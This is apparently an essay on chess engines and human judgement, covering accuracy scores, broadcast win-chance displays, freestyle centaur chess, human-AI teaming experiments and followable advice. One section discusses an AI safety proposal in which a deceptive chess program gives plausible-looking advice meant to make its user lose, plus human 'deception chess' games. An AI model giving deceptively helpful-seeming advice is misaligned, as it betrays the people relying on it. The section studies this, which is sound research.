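After a game, many programs give each player an accuracy score. Anicker calls this perhaps the clearest sign that people and machines have swapped roles, because the score measures human strength by similarity to an engine. Regan and Haworth were already measuring players' errors against an engine in 2011, though the popular label may be recent. This contradicts Anicker's claim that the concept was entirely unknown in chess a few years ago.

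Lichess scores each move by the Win% it loses:

accuracy = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × Win% lost) − 3.1669

It then combines the scores of all the moves into one figure for the game, with more weight on phases in which the evaluation swings a lot. Single moves score as follows:

| Change in evaluation | Win% lost | Accuracy of the move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| From +0.37 to +0.35 | 0.2 | 99% |
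| From 0.00 to −0.50 | 4.6 | 81% |
| From +9.00 to +6.00 | 6.4 | 75% |
| From 0.00 to −3.00 | 25.1 | 31% |

The second row shows that a player loses almost nothing by choosing a move nearly as good as the engine's first choice. The score therefore measures how much a player's moves lose rather than how often they match the engine's. The engine supplies the evaluations, but people decided how heavily to penalise a given loss, and they fitted the Win% curve to games between human players.

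The formula has no term for difficulty, so a player who recaptures a queen and a player who finds the only good move when it is hard to see both score 100%. It can also give the better decision a lower score. In a level position, a trap that lowers the evaluation by half a pawn can be worth setting, as calculated earlier, but it scores 81% whether or not it works. An opponent who falls for it, letting the evaluation rise from −0.50 to +2.00, scores 36% for the reply. The formula counts these as two separate errors, although the first was deliberate and helped to cause the second.

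Mehmet Mars Seven, a researcher at King's College London, maintains that top players often avoid the engine's first recommendation to steer opponents into highly uncertain positions. He developed a Game Intelligence score to give players credit for such decisions, which is meant to measure how well a player weighs risk against potential reward (King's College London, 2025). Any score of this kind needs to distinguish a calculated risk from a mistake that went unpunished. The moves alone may not be enough for that, because a bad move and a deliberate trap can look identical on the board.

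Engine evaluations set the standard for the quality of moves, but accuracy scores do not yet count towards the result of a game. Checkmate, resignation, the clock and the drawing rules decide the result, and Elo ratings depend only on results. If organisers used accuracy to break a tie in a title match, an engine would help to decide who became champion, and players would have a reason to stop setting traps.

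### Practical judgements

Anicker concludes that people in chess "no longer hold the status of epistemically relevant actors", meaning that their judgement no longer counts as a source of knowledge about the game. This is nearly right about the objective merits of a move, although most engine evaluations are only estimates.

A commentator who calls a move good "practically speaking" is making a claim about how playable the resulting position is for a person. An engine evaluation of −0.40 doesn't refute that claim, so the commentator can accept the evaluation and still call the move good.

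Anicker accepts that players may reject an engine line because it is too complex or doesn't suit their style, and that audiences value people for their capacity to fight, suffer and make mistakes. But he treats these as reasons why chess survives as entertainment, and attributes knowledge of the game to engines. Knowing which positions will trouble a particular opponent is also knowledge about chess as people play it, and game results can show whether it is correct.

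The same applies to advice for weaker players. Cohen, in *Automated Chess Commentary's Sorry State And Possible Improvements*, mentions people who collected data from games and found that the Caro-Kann was by far the best opening for lower-rated players with Black. He isn't sure this is true, and players who choose it may simply know their opening better than others do. Still, he takes such results as a sign that advice based on what is theoretically best can mislead these players. An engine evaluation that favours another defence by 10 centipawns is therefore not enough to decide what a beginner should play.

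It is less clear that human experts judge playability well. In the endgame quiz described earlier, people were worse than a program at telling which position had led to a blunder. Nobody seems to have tested commentators by recording which side they find easier to play and comparing this with the results. Commentators may have kept their authority on practical questions mainly because broadcasts had no machine designed to answer them.

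### Winning chances on the 2026 broadcast

The official broadcast of the 2026 title match may have begun to change that. The press release *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (ChessBase, 2026) lists a move predictor, winning-chance estimates, graphics of how the players use their time, and evaluation tracking. Grandmaster Vidit Gujrathi did much to develop the production. Leko, whom that reader remembered commentating without an evaluation bar, now works alongside these tools with Peter Svidler and Maurice Ashley.

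It is unclear how the broadcast computes the winning chances, and this determines whether they measure playability at all. Three methods are plausible. In game 5 of the match, the evaluation was roughly level between moves 21 and 31 but Black had the harder task and less time, so they would probably have given quite different pictures:

| Possible method | Likely display between moves 21 and 31 | Effect of the clock |
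|---|---|---|
| Convert the evaluation with a curve fitted to human games | Even chances | None |
| Use Stockfish's forecast for a game against itself | Almost certainly a draw | None |
| Use a model trained on the results of human games, with ratings and clocks | Perhaps better chances for White | The forecast changes as time runs down |

The first two methods only express the engine's evaluation in another form, while the third estimates playability. Viewers could tell which kind a display uses by watching it while a player thinks for twenty minutes. With either of the first two methods, the displayed chances should stay almost constant once the engine's evaluation has settled. With a model that uses the clock as an input, that player's chances should gradually fall.

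If the move predictor lists the engine's best moves, it predicts what a perfect player would do. A human-move model will sometimes give a high probability to a losing move, so a commentator could use it to say how likely a blunder is before it happens, which an evaluation bar can't show.

The third method is possible. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Buffett, October 2026) compares a new model, Chessbook-1, with Maia-3 and Allie 2.0 on positions from Lichess games played in September, after the training data of all three models ended. For predicting who wins, Allie 2.0 was graded 99 out of 100, Chessbook-1 97 and Maia-3 80. These grades are on Buffett's own scale and are not the share of results predicted correctly. Buffett built Chessbook-1 and, to his credit, reports that a rival did better on this measure. Maia-3 may have done worse partly because it is the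 only one of the three that doesn't use the time left on the clock.

Machines can therefore estimate playability, at least for ordinary online games. It is less clear whether they do it well for two elite players with hours on their clocks, because such games are scarce in the training data. Even a very good model's estimates would be less authoritative than Stockfish's evaluations of a move's objective merits, because human results can refute them. If people keep losing a position where a model gives them a 60% chance of winning, the model is wrong, whereas a Stockfish evaluation of 0.00 may still be correct even if people keep losing the position.

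FIDE could check its estimates by publishing them alongside the results. If White won 60 of 100 unrelated positions in which the broadcast had given White a 60% chance, the observed win rate would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Positions from the same game aren't independent, and a title match has only 14 regular games, so a useful check would need forecasts from many tournaments. Recording the commentators' own estimates before they see the display would also show whether the machine's estimates or the grandmasters' better predict how well people can play a position.

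## Whether a human still adds anything to an engine

Grandmasters may still be better than engines at judging how hard a position is for people, but they are worse at finding the best move. A weaker partner can still improve a stronger one's play by correcting a few of its mistakes. A test of whether people do this for chess engines has to compare the human-engine team with the same engine playing alone.

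Augmentation means that a person does better with a machine's help than alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write them as differences:

augmentation = score together − score of the person alone

synergy = score together − the higher of the two scores alone

A test of synergy needs three results against the same opposition: the person alone, the engine alone, and both together. Suppose a grandmaster scores 0.05 against a strong program, an engine scores 0.50 against it, and the grandmaster scores 0.45 with that engine's help. Augmentation is 0.40, the grandmaster's gain from using the engine. Synergy is −0.05, because the pair scores slightly less than the engine alone.

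### Advanced Chess and the first freestyle tournament

In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each had a PC with an engine and a database of several million games. Kasparov called this Advanced Chess and hoped that combining human strategy with machine calculation would produce the best chess ever played. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in tactics. That is plausible, though ten games are too few to establish it. If he was right, the engine helped Topalov more than it helped him. The match couldn't show whether a human with an engine plays better than the engine alone, because no engine played on its own.

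The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 let engines compete alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and a German computer chess magazine sponsored eight of them on the Playchess server, usually with 60 minutes per side plus 15 seconds a move. Players called a team of a person and an engine a centaur.

Many people expected Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, to win the first event. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that its 16-processor and 32-processor versions both failed to reach the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and the only unaided engine among the eight lost to a grandmaster who had a weaker machine. ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

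Four days later two amateurs won the tournament, playing under the name ZackS. Steven Cramton was rated 1685 and Zackary Stephen about 1400. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600, 2.5–1.5 in the final.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually chose up to three candidates, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each of them analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they compared the engines' evaluations of it. They also knew what kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge, and looked out in particular for the horizon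 effect, in which an engine misses something just beyond the depth of its search.

Kasparov concluded from their win that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The final is weak evidence for this, because it consisted of one win and three draws. ZackS's earlier results are more convincing. ZackS scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main event, finishing a full point ahead of everyone else both times. But nobody measured the quality of the teams' processes, so "better process" mostly means whatever made ZackS win.

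Opening preparation seems to have been a large part of ZackS's success. In the one decisive game of the final, they were still following Stephen's preparation on move 17. They had found the key pawn advance, on move 16, in a recent correspondence game, and Stephen had tried out the opening in hundreds of games on the server. By move 18 they couldn't find any move that solved Black's problems. Five moves later they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first, because a queen move fitted their plan better. They won, but their position was already very good, so we can't tell from this game whether they were right to overrule the engines.

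A larger comparison gives some support to the part of Kasparov's claim about weak players. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, cite work by Krakowski and colleagues, who found no correspondence between the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments. Once everyone had an engine, ordinary playing strength apparently mattered little. Other skills, such as choosing and configuring engines, may have mattered instead.

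### From 2005 to 2008

ZackS's win was not purely luck. Nickel writes in *Freestyle Chess* that they were chasing the leader, Dagh Nielsen, in the penultimate round of the fifth event's final. ChessBase reports that Cramton also reached the final of the eighth event under another name. But they never dominated the tournaments, and they finished 54th out of 112 in the sixth.

That event, in June 2007, gives the best evidence about engines playing alone. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who took part, reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) that about half the participants let their engines play automatically. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone, so human involvement made no visible difference to the chance of qualifying. None of the grandmasters qualified. First place went to Mission Control, the engine Rybka running on 32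 processors without human help.

The final looked better for people. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that centaurs took the first four places and Mission Control came sixth. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won with help from his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the openings they used. But the label "centaur" was used loosely, since one of the four played only two of his nine games as a centaur. Nickel credits that player's result partly to a strong opening book, a file of stored opening moves.

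Mission Control's loss in the first round illustrates what a person could still add to an engine in 2007. Its opponent, Flyingfatman, played White and steered the game into a fashionable opening line, then castled on move 21, a fairly new idea that wasn't in Mission Control's opening book. The engine kept moving quickly when it should have searched for longer. On move 24 Flyingfatman made a bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice on move 30. Mission Control's search didn't reach that sacrifice until two or three moves later, when the position was already lost.

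Automatic engines were also predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, a profile of a freestyle player, describes how he built opening files from human, correspondence, engine and freestyle games, then tested them in online engine tournaments. When he knew his team's opponent was an automatic engine, he prepared specially for it.

Tournament results can't separate what humans contribute from differences in hardware. Kasparov called Hydra no match for a strong player with a weak laptop, but a team using Hydra won the second event, less than a year after the first. On the freestyle rating list of July 2007, Mission Control was rated 2716 and ZackS 2616, a 100-point gap that gives the lower-rated side an expected score of 36%. But one side had 32 processors, and its rating was based on only 17 games.

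### Regan's measurement of the teams' moves

A way around the small number of games is to judge the moves themselves. Regan and colleagues used Rybka 3 to analyse three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008 and games between the leading engines of those years. A statistical model then estimated the Elo rating that best fits the quality of each set of moves:

| Games | All moves | Up to move 60 only |
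|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The freestyle teams lead the engines of their time by 121 points in the first column, an expected score of 67%. But the engine games had about 30 analysed moves per game after move 60, while the freestyle games had fewer than six. Without the moves after move 60, the lead shrinks to 56 points, or 58%. That is about 2.6 standard errors, based on the published margins of error, so the lead is probably real but not certain. The engines of 2013 were level with the teams within the margin of error. Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage over engines had not lasted.

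Many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which might bias Rybka 3's evaluations in their favor. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Regan therefore repeated the comparison with Stockfish 4 for all eight events. He ranked 850 freestyle performances together with 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's first-choice move, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by average error.

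The two measures may disagree partly because of the kind of positions the teams reached. Regan and colleagues found that freestyle games were more forcing, meaning that more positions had one clearly best move, which makes the engine easier to match. Their model predicts that a 2500-rated player would match the engine's first choice 54.5% of the time in the freestyle finals but only 50.0% in the engine games. Unlike a simple count of matching moves, the estimated ratings in the table allow for this difference.

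Neither study cleanly tests synergy, because the engines playing alone were not the teams' own engines on the teams' own hardware. The engine games in the 2014 paper used one processor core per engine, while some freestyle entrants had four-processor machines, but the engines had more time. The finalists were also the best ten of a hundred or more entrants. Together, the tournaments and the measurements make it likely that good teams were somewhat better than engines alone until about 2008. They don't support the popular claim that almost any person improves almost any engine. Regan and colleagues' first analysis of a new freestyle event in 2014 suggested that people still made the games more forcing, but perhaps no longer made them better.

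### How a weak player can correct a strong engine

Lipton and Regan's *Playing Chess With the Devil* uses a puzzle to explain how a person could improve a program that plays far better than they do. In the puzzle, every game ends in a win or a loss. Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, but she doesn't know which one. Before each move, she tries every legal move and lets the program play both sides to the end. If the program's recommended move leads to a loss and another leads to a win, she plays the winning move.

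Alice now plays perfectly. If the program's mistake is in the current position, it makes no mistakes afterwards, so the trial games show the true results. If the mistake comes later, it might make a winning move look lost, but it can't also make a losing alternative look won. So switching never makes her miss a win.

With two programs, Alice can use their disagreements as a warning, much as ZackS did with Shredder and Fritz. But she needs no chess knowledge beyond the rules, and a short script could run the same procedure without her. So the puzzle supports what Kasparov claimed about process but weakens what he claimed about people, since a programmer can build a good process into the engine. Programs still misjudge some positions that people can reason out, such as certain fortresses, and there a person's understanding may add something that more trial games wouldn't.

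### Choosing between Maia and Leela

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the choice between two advisers directly. Their "human" was the Maia network for players rated around 1900, and their machine was a Leela network of nearly equal strength. Neither used any search. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a manager picked one of the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, from 500 opening positions with both colours:

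| Who chooses the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager: Stockfish 14 at depth 1 | 0.48 |
| Expert manager at its best depth | 0.50 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

The results include each partner's separate score and their score together, as a test of synergy requires. Every manager in the table scored higher than the better partner. Choosing between the partners at random gave a score between their separate scores, so variety alone didn't help.

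Deeper search helped the expert surprisingly little as a manager. At depth 15 it would have scored 0.94 playing by itself, yet no expert manager got the team above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", meaning that the expert evaluates each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, even though Maia and Leela will supply the candidate moves.

To put invented numbers on it, suppose move A scores 0.90 if the team then finds three precise moves, and 0.20 if it misses any of them. Move B scores 0.60 with simple play. The expert would find all three moves, so it picks A. If the team finds each one with probability 0.6, it finds all three only 22% of the time, and A is worth

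0.216 × 0.90 + 0.784 × 0.20 = 0.35

A deeper search can make the expert more certain that A is the best move without making A any easier for the team to play. The manager should have compared how playable the moves were for the team instead of comparing their evaluations.

The trained manager received only the position, not the two suggested moves, so it had to learn from the results of games which partner to trust in which kind of position. Its lead over the best expert is 0.04, which is about two standard errors if the two sets of games are independent. Shoresh and Loewenstein calculate nearly three, which the shared openings may justify. The manager had also trained with these partners against this opponent, an advantage the expert didn't have.

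No simple rule describes what the manager learned. It favoured Maia somewhat more often late in the game and when the opponent had fewer legal moves, but no single feature made much difference. A network that received only 15 such features, including material and the king's freedom to move, still reached 0.47. A simpler model that added up weighted features ended up choosing the same partner every time. In the 1980s researchers could say that machines were better at tactics and people at pawn structures, but no such division explained this manager's choices.

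The oracle's 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. At each disagreement, the oracle played out a game after each suggested move, using the actual opponent's replies, and chose the move with the better result. If the programs always play the same move in the same position, the oracle only has to find one winning game and repeat it. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of winning, would include at least one win 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5). Real attempts within a game aren't independent, but an oracle choosing between two similar engines might also score very well. Without that comparison, the 0.80 can't be taken as a measure of what combining human and machine judgement could achieve.

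### When one partner is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela's network with three successively stronger ones, strengthening the opponent to match. With the first, both the expert and the trained manager still outperformed Leela alone, and this time the expert did better than the trained manager. With the two strongest, only the oracle outperformed Leela alone, and it chose Maia's moves sparingly.

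Such choices are hard when the weaker partner is rarely right. Suppose that in 1,000 disagreements the weaker partner has the better move 20 times. A good manager recognises 80% of those cases and wrongly prefers the weaker partner in 10% of the others. The manager then makes 16 correct switches and 98 wrong ones, so the team gains only if a correct switch helps more than six times as much as a wrong one hurts. If the weaker partner were right 400 times, the same manager would make 320 correct switches and 60 wrong ones.

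The gap between any person and today's Stockfish is far larger than the one between a 1900-rated player and a Leela network without search. But the experiment included no real people. A person can explore an engine's lines before deciding, which Maia could not do, and may recognize the types of position that engines misjudge.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, is the best place to look for a human contribution today. The 34th world championship final started in December 2024. By 23 August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!", according to Tani (2026) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, written for the International Correspondence Chess Federation.

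If the final has 17 players, the number the organisers hope for in the next one, 54% of its games is about 73. If more than about 4% of such games had a winner, 73 games without one would be unlikely. The unfinished games may be different, however, because players can agree to a quick draw, while a win may take a long time to play out.

These draws don't settle whether the finalists contribute anything. The finalists may add nothing while the engines hold every position, or each may avoid a rare mistake that an unattended engine would make, so that their contributions cancel out. To prove a contribution, a finalist would have to show that an engine left alone on the same hardware loses some of these games, and the championship has no such entrant.

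People probably add less here than they did in freestyle events. An opponent with days to think can let the engine search past the horizon that defeated Mission Control, and can study an opening surprise before replying. Steering towards positions where the opponent is short of time doesn't help much either. A player can still look for an opening that leads to long-term trouble, but the opponent has plenty of time to check it.

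People still play the game. Entries for the preliminary stage of the world championship rose by 23% in 2026, although the number of players in tournaments for international titles fell by 8% in 2025. Players may enjoy directing the analysis or hope for weaker opponents in the early stages, even if their own judgement rarely changes the result.

### Copying the engine

A team's best strategy is never worse than its engine alone, because the person can always play the engine's move. But a person who always copies the engine adds nothing, so synergy is zero, and one who sometimes overrules it can make the team worse. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment, the team with a random manager scored less than Maia alone, although choosing Maia's move every time was an available option.

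If a correct override gains g on average and a wrong one loses l, overriding the engine helps on average only when the share of correct overrides exceeds l / (g + l). Against a very strong engine, g is usually small because the rejected move was nearly as good, while a wrong override can turn a draw into a loss. With g = 0.02 and l = 0.10, the person must be right more than 83% of the time. Ciancarini and Pareschi call such a person an "asymmetric error channel", meaning someone with many chances to spoil a decision and few to improve it.

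Copying an engine's moves also takes some care. A player has to choose the engine and hardware, decide how long to run it on each move, and enter the move correctly before time runs out. A person can help with these tasks without any judgement about chess. In an earlier freestyle final, endgame bugs and lost connections ruined the first day for Mission Control's operator, and an attentive person might have prevented some of that damage.

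A modern test of whether a human adds anything to an engine would give a team and an unattended engine the same hardware, the same time and the same opponents. If only 5% of games had a winner, detecting an improvement of 0.01 in the expected score at two standard errors would take about 1,000 games by the team and 1,000 by the engine. Organisers could reduce that number by starting from unbalanced openings, in which engines draw less often, and having each side play both colours.

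## Advice for a person who has to carry it out

A correspondence player can consult the engine again after every move, so its first choice is nearly always the right move. Most people who use an engine for advice consult it beforehand, during preparation or a lesson, and then play without it. The best recommendation for them is a move they can follow up on their own, which may not be the one with the highest evaluation.

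Suppose the engine's first choice, A, gives White +2.00 if White then finds two accurate moves, but −1.00 if White misses either. Its second choice, B, gives +1.00 and needs only natural moves afterwards. Lichess's formula converts these evaluations to expected scores of 67.6%, 40.9% and 59.1%. A player who finds each accurate move with probability 0.7 finds both 49% of the time, so A is worth

0.49 × 67.6% + 0.51 × 40.9% = 54.0%

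This is five points less than B. The answer changes with the player:

| Chance of finding each accurate move | Expected score with A | Expected score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54.0% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| 1 (the engine stays available) | 67.6% | 59.1% |

A becomes the better choice once the player finds each move about 83% of the time. A player who sees only +2.00 and +1.00 on the engine's display can't work this out. Barthelemy therefore wants engines to show how hard a line is as well as its evaluation, and to offer weaker players simpler recommendations.

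Advice can also fail because the person does something else. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) treats this as a general problem for systems that advise people, such as a car that suggests an acceleration to its driver. If P(a | r) is the probability that the person does a after hearing recommendation r, then

value of r = sum over all a of P(a | r) × value of a

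A chess engine's ranking assumes that the player always makes the recommended move and continues perfectly.

### Strong programs with weak partners

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess programs meant to play well while leaving positions that a much weaker partner could take over at any moment. They tested them in two forms of team chess. In the tag-team form, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", which people also play for fun, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with it. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks an inferior move because it suits his partner better.

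The weak partner on both teams was the version of Maia that imitates Lichess players rated 1100, roughly the bottom fifth. The opposing team's strong partner was a small Leela network that searched 1,500 positions per move, which the researchers put at about 3050 Elo. A program that scored above 50% was therefore a better partner for Maia than Leela was.

They built three such programs. The tree program adds a search to Maia, guided by Maia's own predictions and evaluations. The expector tests its candidate moves against models of the other players. In the tag-team form, it averages the winning chances over the four possible results of the next two coin tosses, and in hand and brain, it averages them over the moves its partner might make with each piece. The attuned program is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

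| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela (tag-team version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–57% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three were better partners than Leela, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. By the Elo formula, the expector is about 315 points weaker than Leela when each plays alone, but its team is about 119 points stronger than Leela's. The last row shows that being weak or similar to Maia is not enough to make a good partner.

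The expector played slightly weaker moves than Leela, but its partner's better moves more than made up for this. The expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. Its partner, Maia, lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

Only part of that difference comes from moves that were easy to follow up. The rest comes from the expector inducing mistakes by the opposing Maia. Hamade and colleagues tested the two effects separately. A version of the program that only tried to induce mistakes by the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%. The 57% is the better guide to how much followable advice is worth by itself, as it would be for someone following a treatment plan, who has no opponent to make mistakes.

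In hand and brain, Maia, the weaker partner, played the move Leela intended 64% of the time and the move the tree program intended 76% of the time. Even so, Maia's moves were slightly worse when the tree program chose the piece than when Maia played unaided. The tree program's team apparently won because its opponents made larger mistakes in reply. Leela also helped surprisingly little, since Maia alone still scored 40% against the team of Leela and Maia.

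The programs' success depended on how well their design matched their partner. When both teams had a Maia trained on players rated 1900, the tag-team tree program designed for the 1100 version scored only 41.5%. Programs designed for the 1900 version still beat Leela with the weaker partner, so overestimating a partner seems safer than underestimating one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the programs designed for weaker players took risks on traps that stronger players saw through.

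They also tried partners that imitated 23 individual Lichess players. An expector given only each player's approximate rating scored a median of 53.3% and clearly outscored Leela with 18 of the 23. But the expector designed for Maia scored 44% when its partner was a version of Stockfish weakened to the strength of the 1100 Maia, because the weakened Stockfish and Maia make different mistakes.

All the partners in the experiment were programs. The results show that the strongest partner isn't necessarily the best one for a weak player. Similarly, Shoresh and Loewenstein's expert manager chose moves its team couldn't follow up. The experiment didn't test whether the programs would help people, who might play differently from any Maia when they share a game.

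### Later tests

No published study seems to have given people these programs as partners. The closest is *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), in which 21 members of a chess club played hand and brain with a Maia rated 1500. Before each move, they chose whether to name the piece or make the move. Players mostly kept their role, and their team's moves were worse after a switch. Switching may have disrupted their play, or they may have switched when the position became difficult. Everyone had the same partner, so the study can't show which kind of partner is best.

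A direct test would need fairly few games. If people gained as much as Maia did from the version of the expector that only helps, they would score 57% against teams with Leela. After about 200 games, that score would be two standard errors above 50%.

Software researchers have studied a similar handover between language models, where a strong model starts a programming task and a cheaper, weaker one finishes it. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that the weaker model did worse when it received less of the stronger model's working record. When the weaker model started and the stronger one finished, removing part of the weaker model's record improved the result. *AgentBaton* (2026) looked at tasks where the weaker model failed after an early handover but succeeded after the next one. By the later handover, there was usually a working draft, some feedback from tests and a narrower job left to do.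 The researchers picked these cases because the later handover had worked, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The game-theoretic value of a chess position does not depend on why the earlier moves were played, but a person who takes over the position may still need to know why.

### Advisors who may be lying

A player who can't follow a strong program's reasoning also has trouble telling good advice from sabotage. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying this with two kinds of chess program, one that gives advice to help the player win and one that tries to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind but not which one they had.

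Perfect play often looks strange to people, so Miller and colleagues suggest that the friendly program may have to recommend strong moves that also look strong to the player. Otherwise, the player might reject a good move, even one they could have followed up well. The deceptive program would also benefit from choosing moves that look good, and it can repeat anything the friendly one says, so a clear explanation doesn't prove that a program is honest.

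People ignore a lot of advice. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) gave computer advice to players of Diplomacy, a board game with private negotiations. Novices accepted about a third of the suggested moves, and experienced players accepted 6.4%. These rates may not carry over to chess, because Diplomacy isn't a game of complete information. If they did, a suggestion worth six points to a novice would bring two on average, since the novice would accept it a third of the time. A suggestion worth four points would bring three if the novice accepted it three times in four.

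Members of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI, tried a human version called deception chess. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a weak player, Alex, played White against the program Komodo 12 with advice from three stronger amateurs, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The participants' strength ranged from very roughly 800–900 to 1500–1600, and the organiser estimated Komodo's at about 1200–1300. Alex and his advisors discussed the moves in a group chat for two and a half hours.

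Alex won. The dishonest advisors gave mostly good advice at first to gain his trust, and the game ended before they could exploit it much, though one did persuade him to make a bad pawn advance on move 17. On move 21 the honest advisor recommended an aggressive queen move. A dishonest advisor also thought it was best, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

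On move 30 the honest advisor suggested a pawn advance that he thought led to a simple winning ending. It looked like a sacrifice, so the others distrusted it and Alex played something else. After the game Alex thought there was a 70% chance that the honest advisor was the man who had invented the worry about the queen. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the people, which he found easier than thinking of good moves himself. This worked when the advisors were only moderately better than he was. It might not work with an engine that chooses a move because of a position twenty plies later.

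The player in the second game was new to chess, and his advisors were rated around 1900 on Chess.com. Short of time, he took a rook with his knight, although the honest advisor insisted this was a terrible blunder. He lost his queen as a result and was checkmated twelve moves later. He had also mixed up chess notation and hadn't realised that two of the advisors were lying.

The organiser ran only these two games. One win in two is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and the games differed in too many ways to blame the second result on the larger gap in skill. There were also no games in which the players played alone, to show whether the advice helped, or with three honest advisors, to show how much the lies hurt their results.

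Miller and colleagues suggest a design in which the player picks a move before hearing any advice, then must either keep it or switch to a suggested one. If an engine evaluated both moves, each game would provide dozens of comparisons instead of a single result.

### When the lesson applies elsewhere

Advice that a person can follow matters most when the person has to continue without the machine, their own result counts, and checking the advice takes a lot of effort. If the machine stays available, the person can take its first choice at every step, as in the last row of the table for moves A and B. If nobody cares how well the person does, the machine can finish the job.

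The effort needed to check an engine's line affects both how well a player can play it and how much they can trust it. A player at home can test the line against every plausible reply and learn the follow-up, so even a difficult line may become playable. There is no time for that during a game. Checking is hard even with complete information, because a player can see every piece and still miss the refutation.

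| Activity | Must the person continue alone? | Does the person's own result count? | Is checking costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tournament game after preparation | Yes | Yes | Not at home, but very at the board |
| Correspondence chess | No | Yes | No |
| A professional Go game after training | Yes | Yes | Not in training, but very during the game |
| Finding out whether a theorem is true | No | No | Not if a program can check the proof |
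| Understanding why it is true | Yes, at least in part | Yes | Yes |

Correspondence chess fails the first test because players can consult an engine throughout the game. Go passes the first two tests and shows why the third matters. Professional Go players improved once they had superhuman programs, and Keren cites a large analysis which found that their decisions also became more novel. The programs recommended what was best for their own play, with no allowance for a human partner. This still helped the professionals, who presumably had the skill and time to work out in training which ideas they could use. The Go evidence counts against any claim that advice must be adapted to be useful. It doesn't show whether adapted advice would have helped more, or whether amateurs can learn as much from the same programs.

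### Proofs and understanding

AI can now solve major open problems in mathematics. On 11 September 2026, a week after one such success, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new methods, which mathematicians explained and simplified over years of talks and discussions until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of answers will cut this process short.

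A proof that nobody can build on is like move A in the chess example for a player who can't find the next two moves. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, had already said in June that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). If that is the goal, the mathematician's own result counts, and a less general theorem whose proof people can extend may be worth more than a stronger one whose proof they can't.

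Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example of how much a person can learn without reaching the answer. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He started with cubes and wrote down the differences between them, then the differences between those:

| Numbers | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
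| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

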